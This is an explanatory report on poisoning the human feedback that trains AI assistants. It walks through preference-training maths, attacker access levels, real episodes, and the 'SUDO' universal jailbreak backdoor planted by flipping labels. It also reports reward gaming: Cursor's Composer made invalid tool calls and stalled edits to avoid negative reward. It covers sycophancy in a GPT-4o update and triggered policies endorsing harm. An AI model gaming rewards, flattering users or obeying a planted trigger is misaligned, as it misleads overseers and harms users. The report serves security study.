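# How malicious users can poison the feedback that trains AI assistants

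## How ratings and conversations train a language model

Feedback poisoning is an attack on an AI model through the human judgments that its developer trains it on. Companies that run chat assistants collect conversations and ratings from their users and train later versions on some of this material. Most of it is honest, but a hostile user can choose prompts and ratings that teach the model something its developer never intended, such as a false fact or a secret word that switches off its refusals. Research on the subject dates mostly from 2023 onwards and consists largely of experiments in which researchers poison the training data of their own models. How much a bad rating can do depends on how it is used in training, so this report explains the training first.

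A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far, and writes by picking one token after another. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. At this stage the model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so the developer then trains it further using human feedback.

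This section uses one example for all the steps, taken from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026). A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The courteous answer suggests apologizing, giving a reason and offering a new date. The curt answer advises the student to say they are busy and let the professor deal with it.

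### Example answers and comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. A person, or a strong existing model, writes the courteous answer to the student's question, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make that answer more probable, token by token. If a developer reuses customers' conversations as example answers, they are added at this step. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this step used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model.

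Next the developer collects preference data, meaning records of which of two answers a person preferred, or of a thumbs up or down on one answer. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the student's question, and a rater picks the courteous one. The record holds the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser). Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Because honest raters often disagree, a hostile label does not stand out merely by going against the majority.

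### The reward model

People cannot rate every answer that a model writes during training, so the developer trains a second network to do it for them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, a formula from 1952 in which the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

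$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the sign $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

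$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training averages this over all the pairs. Suppose that, partway through, the reward model scores the courteous answer 2 and the curt answer 1 (invented numbers). A hostile rater then marks the worse answer as the preferred one, which is called label flipping.

| Label in the record | Preferred score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of that label | Loss | Effect of a training step |
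|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: courteous preferred | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | Courteous score up, curt score down |
| Flipped: curt preferred | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | Courteous score down, curt score up |

The slope of the loss gives the strength of each label's push on the reward model. It equals one minus the probability the model predicted for that label, so the honest label pushes with a strength of 0.27 and the flipped label pushes the other way with a strength of 0.73. At that moment in training, a flipped label that contradicts the model's prediction therefore has nearly three times the effect of an honest label that confirms it.

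Honest raters can still outvote a hostile one. If 99 of 100 raters prefer the courteous answer, the loss on this pair is smallest when the predicted probability of that preference is 0.99, which corresponds to a score gap of about 4.6 in the courteous answer's favour. The one hostile vote shrinks the gap but does not reverse it.

### Policy optimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses these scores to train the policy, the language model that writes the answers. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It receives the student's question and writes a fresh answer, perhaps one that resembles neither of the originals. The reward model scores it. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the cycle repeats over thousands of prompts. The usual objective is to maximize

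$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $D$ is the set of prompts, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the starting model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and prevents it from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer.

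PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the classic algorithm for this objective. It compares each answer's reward with an estimate of the expected reward, raises the probability of tokens that did better than expected, and limits how much one round of training can change any token's probability. GRPO, a newer related algorithm, replaces the separate estimate with the average score of a group of answers that the policy generates for the same prompt. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check of whether the solution is correct, so there are no ratings to poison in that part of training.

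If training could reach the objective's exact maximum, the result would have a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With scores of 2 and 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the courteous answer over the curt one rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. If poisoning had swapped the scores, the odds would fall by the same factor. The formula also implies that an attacker can't use scores to promote an answer that the starting model never writes, because its probability stays at zero whatever its score. In practice, even an answer with a small nonzero probability rarely earns a reward, because the policy rarely writes it.

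### Training on the ratings directly: DPO and KTO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the ideal policy and solved it for the reward. The reward of an answer turns out to be $\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers in a pair and so cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Let $d(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ measure how much more probable the policy now makes an answer than the starting model did. Putting the difference in rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss then gives

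$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\, d(x,y_w) - \beta\, d(x,y_l) \big)$$

averaged over the pairs. The policy's own probabilities, through $d$, now stand where the reward model's scores stood. At the start the policy equals the reference model, $d$ is zero for both answers, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69, whichever way the label points. A training step on the honest record pushes the courteous answer's probability up and the curt answer's down. On a flipped record it does the reverse.

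The DPO loss depends only on the two answers in the record. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case in which the data rank one answer above another and omit a third, which the starting model never writes. A policy can reach the lowest DPO loss and still give the third answer a large share of the probability. The RLHF objective, with its drift penalty, prevents this.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) does without pairs altogether. It trains the policy on single answers marked good or bad, which is what a thumbs button produces. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, define the loss as the average of

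$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \lambda_y - v(x,y), \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(d(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is marked good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - d(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is marked bad} \end{cases}$$

where $d(x,y)$ measures, as in DPO, how much more probable the answer has become since the start. The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's overall drift from the starting model (the KL divergence again), which the algorithm estimates roughly from each batch of examples. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, and both are normally 1; $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies. The value $v$ is the benefit that the formula attributes to a human reader, and $\beta$ controls how quickly it levels off. With the default weights a thumbs up on the curt answer starts at a loss of 0.5,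 and the way to reduce it is to make the curt answer more probable relative to the reference point. A thumbs down pushes the other way.

DPO and KTO weight suspicious labels differently as training goes on. DPO gives a pair more weight the more strongly the policy's changes so far contradict its label. KTO gives an answer less weight when its probability has moved very far in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this helps KTO ignore mislabelled data, but risks ignoring hard but correct examples too. Neither effect helps at the very start of training, when the policy has not changed and hostile and honest labels have equal weight.

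Companies can also combine these methods. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added new signals, including one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

Data poisoning means putting examples into training data to change what the trained model does. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes attacks that degrade a model's overall performance from attacks that change its behaviour on a small set of inputs. The second kind includes backdoors, which are behaviours learned in training that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a word or phrase.

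In a harmless example, an attacker adds the word "marmalade" to questions about etiquette and always votes for the curt answer. On ordinary questions the honest raters outvote the attacker, as in the calculation with 99 votes. On questions that contain "marmalade" the attacker is the only rater, so every label favors the curt answer. The model can fit both sets of labels by being courteous in general and curt after "marmalade". It needs enough poisoned examples to learn that the word matters, because the honest labels on otherwise similar questions favor courteous answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023) used the same method in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* to plant a universal jailbreak backdoor, whose trigger makes the model comply with any harmful request.

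The poisoning rate is the share of a stated dataset that the attacker supplied or altered, so it depends heavily on which dataset is used. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught refusal. They calculated the poisoning rate for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as a share of the refusal examples, so a rate of 2% means 90 examples, or less than 0.4% of the whole set.

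The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, the test prompts contain the trigger. If 150 of 200 "marmalade" questions get a curt answer, the rate is 75%. That figure means little without a second test of the same questions with the trigger removed. If 140 of them still get a curt answer, the trigger has little effect. Success rates from different papers are only loosely comparable, partly because the judging varies. Sanderson and colleagues inspected answers by hand, while *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to grade open-ended answers.

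Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because their prompts contain the trigger only by accident. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed this early on in image recognition, with a street-sign classifier that could do well on a customer's own test images and yet mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign carried a special sticker. Poisoned reward models behave similarly. Rando and Tramèr found that a clean reward model picked the answer human raters had preferred 73.1% of the time, while one with a tenth of its training data poisoned did so 74.1% of the time on the same trigger-free test. Searching blindly for the trigger is not promising either, because Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token triggers.

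Narrow changes without a trigger can also go undetected. When Hillel and colleagues put false facts directly into preference data, the model's score on a short general-knowledge benchmark went from 63.2% to 62.9%. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o involved no attacker, but it made the model markedly more sycophantic (eager to flatter and agree). The company's offline evaluations still looked good, and it had no deployment test for sycophancy.

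### How a label reaches the policy

With a reward model, a rater's label affects the policy only through the scores that the reward model gives to new answers. As Rando and Tramèr point out, the attacker who voted for curt answers after "marmalade" can neither control nor rate what the policy writes during PPO. The backdoor reaches the policy only if the reward model also gives high scores to curt answers that the attacker never saw, the trigger appears in the PPO prompts, and the policy writes curt answers to those prompts often enough for the high scores to reinforce them. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer reuses the raters' prompts for PPO, which supplies the trigger. InstructGPT was trained with a separate set of about 31,000 PPO prompts, all from customers and none with human labels.

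DPO and KTO train the policy directly on the labels. The answer the attacker approved appears in the loss, and each training step on that record makes it more probable relative to the alternative (in DPO) or the reference point (in KTO). Even an unprivileged user, who can only write prompts and rate the model's answers, can exploit this. They cannot dictate the text of an answer, but once the model has written a suitable one, they can make it a training target by voting for it.

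## What a user can put into the training data

Every record of preference data contains a prompt, one or two answers and a label. Published attacks differ in which of these parts the attacker chooses. If researchers wrote every part, a successful attack is weak evidence about what an ordinary user could do through a chat window.

### Four levels of access

Suppose again that someone wants the word "marmalade" to make an assistant curt. How they can go about it depends on their access.

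| Attacker | Chooses | Does not choose | How they would plant the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset editor | Prompts, answers and labels | Nothing is out of reach | Writes questions containing "marmalade", writes a curt answer to each and marks it as preferred |
| Hired annotator | Prompts and labels | Answers, which the developer's models write | Writes the questions and picks the curter of the answers on offer |
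| Unprivileged user | Prompts and votes | Answers, which the deployed model writes | Asks the assistant the questions and votes for any curt answers it gives |
| User whose votes the developer ignores | Prompts | Answers and labels | Can get "marmalade" into the prompts, but cannot reward curt answers |

An employee might have a dataset editor's access, and so might an outsider whose dataset a developer downloads and uses. Researchers often start with this level of access because it shows the most that poisoning could achieve. Hillel and colleagues placed 200 finished records about invented creatures among 1,800 ordinary ones. The trained model picked the false statement in 97% of two-choice questions, compared with at most 65% when they used only prompts and votes.

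Rando and Tramèr's universal jailbreak backdoor assumed an attacker with the access of a hired annotator. An annotator has some advantages over an ordinary user. The developer pays for the annotator's labels and intends to train on them. The answers may also come from models that have not yet learned to refuse, so the annotator may have a harmful answer to pick. Some annotators also write answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's annotators rank answers and rewrite poor ones, so they choose the text of the rewritten answers as well.

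An unprivileged user can influence the answer only through the prompt. Asking for a curt reply will usually produce one, but the request is then recorded along with the reply. The easiest thing for the model to learn from the thumbs up is to be curt when asked, which it already does. The attacker needs the effect to carry over to questions that contain no such request, and Hillel and colleagues showed that this can happen. The user also has no guarantee that the developer will train on the vote.

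Some developers reuse people's prompts but mostly ignore their votes. Meta starts with real conversations, removes those that fail safety and privacy checks, thins out near-duplicates and limits conversations with any one AI character to 3% of the sample. Trained annotators or a reward model then judge the answers. Under this setup, a hostile user controls only their own side of the conversation.

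A user who controls only the prompts can still have some influence on the model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues stripped all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so that it could not reward them. The policy's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They concluded that the policy had copied the style of the conversations in its prompts. Nobody was attacking the model, and emoji use is probably much easier to instill than a false belief. A prompt-only user might have more effect by helping another attacker plant Rando and Tramèr's backdoor, which needs its trigger to appear in the PPO prompts.

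Developers have a good reason to keep using fresh prompts. In a live test at Meta, training on prompts from conversations with the latest model, instead of earlier versions, increased active users' engagement with the characters by 10.6%.

### What counts as feedback poisoning

Feedback poisoning is easy to confuse with other attacks on AI assistants. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the assistant reads, such as a web page or an email. The instructions can take over that conversation but don't change the model's parameters. An attacker can also plant false entries in an assistant's memory, the notes that some assistants keep about a user and reread in later conversations. A false note can mislead that one user for months, until someone deletes it.

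Feedback poisoning changes the model's parameters, so it can affect everyone who uses the retrained model. The developer can't undo it by deleting a stored note and has to train the model again or return to an earlier version.

Honest feedback can do damage in the same way. If people sincerely prefer flattery, training on their votes will produce a model that flatters. Poisoning differs only in the rater's purpose, and none of the loss functions for reward models, DPO or KTO has a term for purpose. An episode is therefore feedback poisoning if someone gave feedback in order to change a model's parameters and the feedback did change them. Three well-documented cases each fail to meet this definition for a different reason.

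Microsoft released the chatbot **Tay** on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016, and in less than a day it was posting racist and sexist messages. CNN (2016) reported that users could make it repeat anything by telling it to "repeat after me", and that some tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Microsoft took Tay offline the next day and blamed a "coordinated attack".

Repeating a sentence on command involves no learning, so that part of the episode looks more like a prompt injection. But Tay also picked up new language from the people it talked to. According to CNN, Microsoft had filtered the public data that Tay started from, but apparently not what it learned afterwards. PCWorld noted that Microsoft had not explained exactly how the attack worked, and that many people believed Tay also learned the phrases it repeated. The users clearly had bad intent, but it is uncertain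 how much they changed the system and how much they only got it to repeat their words. Both reports describe an attack through conversation, not through ratings.

**The sycophantic GPT-4o update.** This update changed the model's parameters without any attacker being involved. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company had seen that the model was flattering people and encouraging their anger and impulsive decisions. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

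OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and mentioned that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to behave. The second, published on 2 May, described the training in more detail. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The added signal from thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not claim that the thumbs data alone caused the problem.

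Whether an added signal has this effect can depend on its weight. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 2 and a flattering one 1, while the thumbs signal scores them 1 and 3 (invented numbers). If thumbs make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 1.8 to 1.4. At 40%, with the same scores, the flattering answer wins by 1.8 to 1.6. The effect of hostile votes likewise depends on how heavily the developer weights the signal they feed into.

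User approval also influenced the decision to launch. Before a release, OpenAI tries the new model on a small group of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use it. Because these results were good, OpenAI launched the model even though some expert testers had reported that it felt slightly off. The company later called that the wrong decision. A test that relies on user ratings offers little protection when those ratings are the source of the problem.

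**Praise for obeying a jailbreak.** A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it is meant to refuse. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines feedback that people type into the conversation, such as "great job" or a complaint, in two public collections of chat logs. For each collection, Liu and colleagues used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of 1,000 user messages whose answers had drawn praise, 1,000 whose answers had drawn complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. In both collections, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. Liu and colleagues read through them and found users praising models for complying with improper requests. Many of the praised prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, were jailbreak attempts.

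The difference in toxicity is small, and the method for finding feedback was rough. GPT-4o-mini sorted the messages into praise, complaints and neither, and on fully annotated conversations it agreed with human annotators only about 55% of the time. Liu and colleagues think users praised the model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks, which suggests that they cared about the current conversation rather than a future model. If so, they were not poisoning the feedback on purpose. But a developer who treated their praise as a thumbs up would still train the model to comply with harmful requests, much as a deliberate attack would.

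### What companies report about user signals

Meta, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor have each published findings on signals from their own users, which suggest that ratings are hard to use for training even when all users are honest.

Meta collected thumbs up, thumbs down, "love" reactions and written feedback from users of its chat characters, and recorded whether they kept chatting within ten minutes. For most of these signals, Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict whether an answer would prompt the signal. In a small study, the predictors for thumbs up and continued chatting ranked chatbot versions much as Meta's main reward model did, which suggested they could be used as rewards.

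They turned out to be unsuitable for direct optimization. People often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs up to the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes were being exchanged, which rewarded flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the GPT-4o episode. The ratio of positive to negative votes differed greatly between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could predict votes well by recognizing the topic without assessing the answer's quality. It also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns.

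A failed release made Meta more cautious. The reward model based on user traffic scored version 12 of the chatbot higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, while the one based on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. Engagement among active users then fell by 2.9% in a live test. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model.

Meta ended up using only the predictors for thumbs up and continued chatting, and only in rejection sampling, where a model writes several answers to a prompt, scoring models rank them, and the best answer becomes an example for SFT if its score is high enough. The user-signal predictors supply additional scores for the ranking. This makes an attack difficult, because hostile votes would have to shift a predictor that also learns from many other users, and the predictor's score would then have to change which of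 the model's own answers is chosen. Meta chose this arrangement to avoid over-optimization, and any protection against attackers is a side effect.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users of its assistant Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. An automatic classifier looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, replace their own moral judgment or take over a personal decision. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. For all three kinds of risk, such conversations received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

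Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because the ratings applied to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Approval was again above average in conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. But it was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's words or judgments in ways that didn't reflect their own values, often because they expressed regret. People can mark down a mistake only if they notice it, so if an attacker planted a plausible false fact, honest users who believed it might well reward the model for repeating it.

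A reward model does not necessarily inherit all of this bias. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate up to 32 answers to each, and let a standard Anthropic reward model pick the best. Picking from more answers barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. The reward model did not show the strong preference for such answers that raw thumbs data would suggest, but it did not discourage them either.

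Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, retrains on live use much faster. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model's parameters and tests the new version before release. It first used the technique on Tab, its code-completion feature.

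Cursor's training signal comes from what programmers do, so they don't need to press a thumbs button. Jackson and colleagues don't give the full reward formula, but part of the reward depends on the model's edits, and they track whether those edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In one live comparison, the retrained model's edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. In principle, a hostile user could reward bad code by keeping it and not complaining. Cursor describes the signal as noisy and needs large batches to make progress, so a single user's behaviour would probably have little effect unless it was very consistent and concerned something that few others asked about.

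Jackson and colleagues describe manipulation by the model itself. Composer sometimes has to call a tool, for instance to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. It also began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, and Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the number of edits was falling. Both problems arose from small decisions about what to count, and a malicious user could look for similar gaps.

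### Public voting sites

Some of the votes used as training data are cast outside AI companies' own products. On compar:IA, a site that the French government opened in October 2024, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. The government publishes the data openly, partly so that developers can use it for RLHF and DPO, although the terms forbid training on answers from proprietary models and some others. Of the 25 people who answered a survey about their use of the data, about a third said they trained models with it.

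A voter on such a site has the same access as an unprivileged user, except that the model later trained on the vote may be different from the two that wrote the answers. This could let an attacker reward text that the trained model would rarely write by itself, as long as one of the models on the site writes it.

The site requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers. This protects privacy and makes it easy to take part, but someone who downloads the votes may be unable to tell whether a hundred strange ones came from one person. An automatic filter excludes about 5% of conversations before publication. Termignon and colleagues say the filter is meant to catch personal data, so it would not stop a hostile vote on an otherwise ordinary conversation.

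Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, works in much the same way on a larger scale, and developers have a strong incentive to train on its data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates that 61.4% of the data went to proprietary model providers, and that training on such data can significantly improve a model's ranking on the site.

Two studies from January 2025 examined whether people could rig those rankings. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a program can identify them from their answers with very high accuracy. An attacker could then vote for a favourite whenever it appeared. With more than 190 models on the site, however, it would appear in only about 1% of comparisons, and moving it up a single place could take over 10,000 votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in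 *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker who also rigged votes between the favourite's rivals could raise its rank with only hundreds of votes. This works because Arena computes its rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which every vote can affect every model's place. In one demonstration with about 27,000 new votes, a small model climbed 15 places, compared with one place under normal voting. Min and colleagues simulated the attacks on about 1.7 million past votes to avoid contaminating the live site, and both teams warned Arena in 2024. The experiments measured rankings, not the effect of training a model on rigged votes, but those votes would become false labels if they ended up in a released dataset.

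### Organized campaigns and confirmed cases

People have also organized efforts to poison AI, but the best-known, Poison Fountain, targets web text rather than ratings. The campaign began in January 2026 and asks website owners to serve corrupted material to the crawlers that collect text for AI training.

None of the episodes above is a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning the feedback used to train a deployed language model. Hillel and colleagues demonstrated their attack only on open models they trained themselves, and point out that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate. They also reported the weakness to major providers.

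The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. Users can't see which of their votes a company trains on, so an outsider would struggle to trace a model's odd behaviour back to feedback. The company is better placed to do so, but it would first have to notice the behaviour, and it would have little reason to look if the backdoor responds to one rare word.

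## A secret word that unlocks every harmful request

A backdoor triggered by one rare word is most dangerous if the word works on any request. In November 2023, Rando and Tramèr, two researchers at ETH Zurich, planted the first such universal jailbreak backdoor through preference data, in open models that they trained themselves. Their trigger was "SUDO", after the command that gives a Unix user an administrator's powers. Anyone who knows the trigger only has to add it to the end of a request, whereas an ordinary jailbreak requires searching for wording that gets past the model's safety training.

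### The attacker's goals and powers

Besides making the trigger work, the attacker wants the model to stay safe on all other requests, so that the developer notices nothing.

The attacker is a hired annotator, whose job includes writing harmful prompts because developers need them to teach a model to refuse. The attacker writes one, adds "SUDO", receives two answers from a model and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. For the attack to work, these labels must reverse the reward model's judgment when the trigger is present, and only then:

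$$r(x,\, y_{\text{safe}}) > r(x,\, y_{\text{harm}}) \qquad \text{but} \qquad r(x+t,\, y_{\text{safe}}) < r(x+t,\, y_{\text{harm}})$$

Here $x$ is a harmful prompt, and $x+t$ is the same prompt with the trigger added. Of two answers, $y_{\text{safe}}$ is the less harmful and $y_{\text{harm}}$ the more harmful. Training on honest labels already produces the inequality on the left. The attacker has to add the one on the right while keeping the left one true.

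### The experiment

Running a real annotation project would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on data that Anthropic had already released. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected it. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a language model into giving harmful answers. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the *more* harmful one, and the released data list the other as preferred. Rando and Tramèr trained on about 42,500 of these comparisons.

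The researchers took a random share of the comparisons, added "SUDO" to the end of each prompt and swapped the two labels, leaving the answers unchanged. Although they were editing a finished dataset, they changed only what an annotator controls.

Rando and Tramèr followed the usual order of training. They first fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions (7B and 13B) of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, on the preferred answers in Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data. To make a reward model, they gave the fine-tuned model a final layer that outputs a score and trained it on the harmlessness comparisons. They then used PPO to train the fine-tuned model against that reward model, on prompts from the same comparisons. All three steps used poisoned data.

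### The effect on the reward model

Rando and Tramèr tested each reward model on about 2,200 held-out comparisons, once unchanged and once with "SUDO" added to every prompt. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the answer the original annotators had judged less harmful.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
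| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212 conversations) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% (4,253 conversations) | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

With 212 poisoned conversations, the 7B model's accuracy on triggered prompts fell from 73.3% to 42.5%. Its accuracy on clean prompts did not drop at any poisoning rate, and the 13B model's clean accuracy varied by about a point in either direction. So few examples are enough because no honest labels contradict the attacker's, as with "marmalade".

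An accuracy of 42.5% is still far from a full reversal. Random guessing would score 50%, so at this poisoning rate the trigger produces only a mild preference for harmful answers. An exact reversal of the clean 7B model would score 26.7%, because it would be wrong wherever the clean model was right. At 5% poisoning, the reward model's accuracy is close to that, at 28.2%, and doubling the poisoning rate lowers it by only one more point.

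The reversal also became stronger as the poisoning rate rose. In the heavily poisoned models, the more clearly the reward model favoured the safe answer in a pair without the trigger, the more clearly it tended to favour the harmful answer with it. This matters for the next stage because PPO responds to the size of the scores as well as their order.

Choosing carefully which conversations to poison made no consistent difference. Rando and Tramèr tested an "oracle" attacker, who poisons the conversations where the two answers differ most in harmfulness. At a poisoning rate of 3%, this attacker did better than random selection, lowering triggered accuracy to 29.0% rather than 38.2%. At 0.5%, the oracle did worse, at 49.1% against 42.5%. Poisoning only conversations about murder gave similar results overall. Six other triggers worked about as well as the original word, including a single dollar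 sign, a row of question marks and "BeHarmfulNow".

### The effect on the policy

A poisoned reward model does harm only when it is used to train a policy, so Rando and Tramèr tested the policies too. They had each policy answer 224 held-out prompts with and without the trigger "SUDO", then scored the answers with a clean reward model. They deleted the trigger before scoring so that only the answers could affect the results. They set their threshold at the point where the spread of scores showed that triggered answers had become clearly more harmful, not at a fixed attack success rate.

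Both the 7B and the 13B policy reached that point at a poisoning rate of about 5%, or some 2,100 conversations. The effect was stronger at 10%. Adding "SUDO" to prompts for an unpoisoned model did nothing, so the word is not a jailbreak by itself.

One prompt in the published samples asks whether to run over a person who is blocking the road. With the trigger, the 7B policy at 4% poisoning replied "Please don't do this." At 5%, the 13B policy approved, while the 7B policy rambled about the scenario and asked what to do. At 10%, both approved.

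Without the trigger, the average harmlessness score held steady as poisoning increased. That is good evidence that the model stayed safe, but weaker evidence that nobody would notice a problem. In the published samples, both policies at 10% poisoning answered untriggered harmful prompts with only three dots, which a harmlessness score does not penalize. The unpoisoned models also gave poor answers, often replying "Sorry, what?", and Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their RLHF training was brittle and sometimes produced useless text.

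They also looked for ways to get below 5%, using the 7B policy and a poisoning rate of 3%:

- **Two passes of PPO through the data instead of one.** The backdoor now appeared, but it was weaker than at 5% with one pass. Two passes at 3% show the policy more triggered prompts in total than one pass at 5%, so Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number seen.
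- **Poisoning only conversations about murder.** This also succeeded, but mainly on requests about murder. The 3% is a share of the whole dataset, so the share within that one topic was much higher.
- **Training for helpfulness as well as harmlessness.** This made no difference to how well the backdoor generalized.

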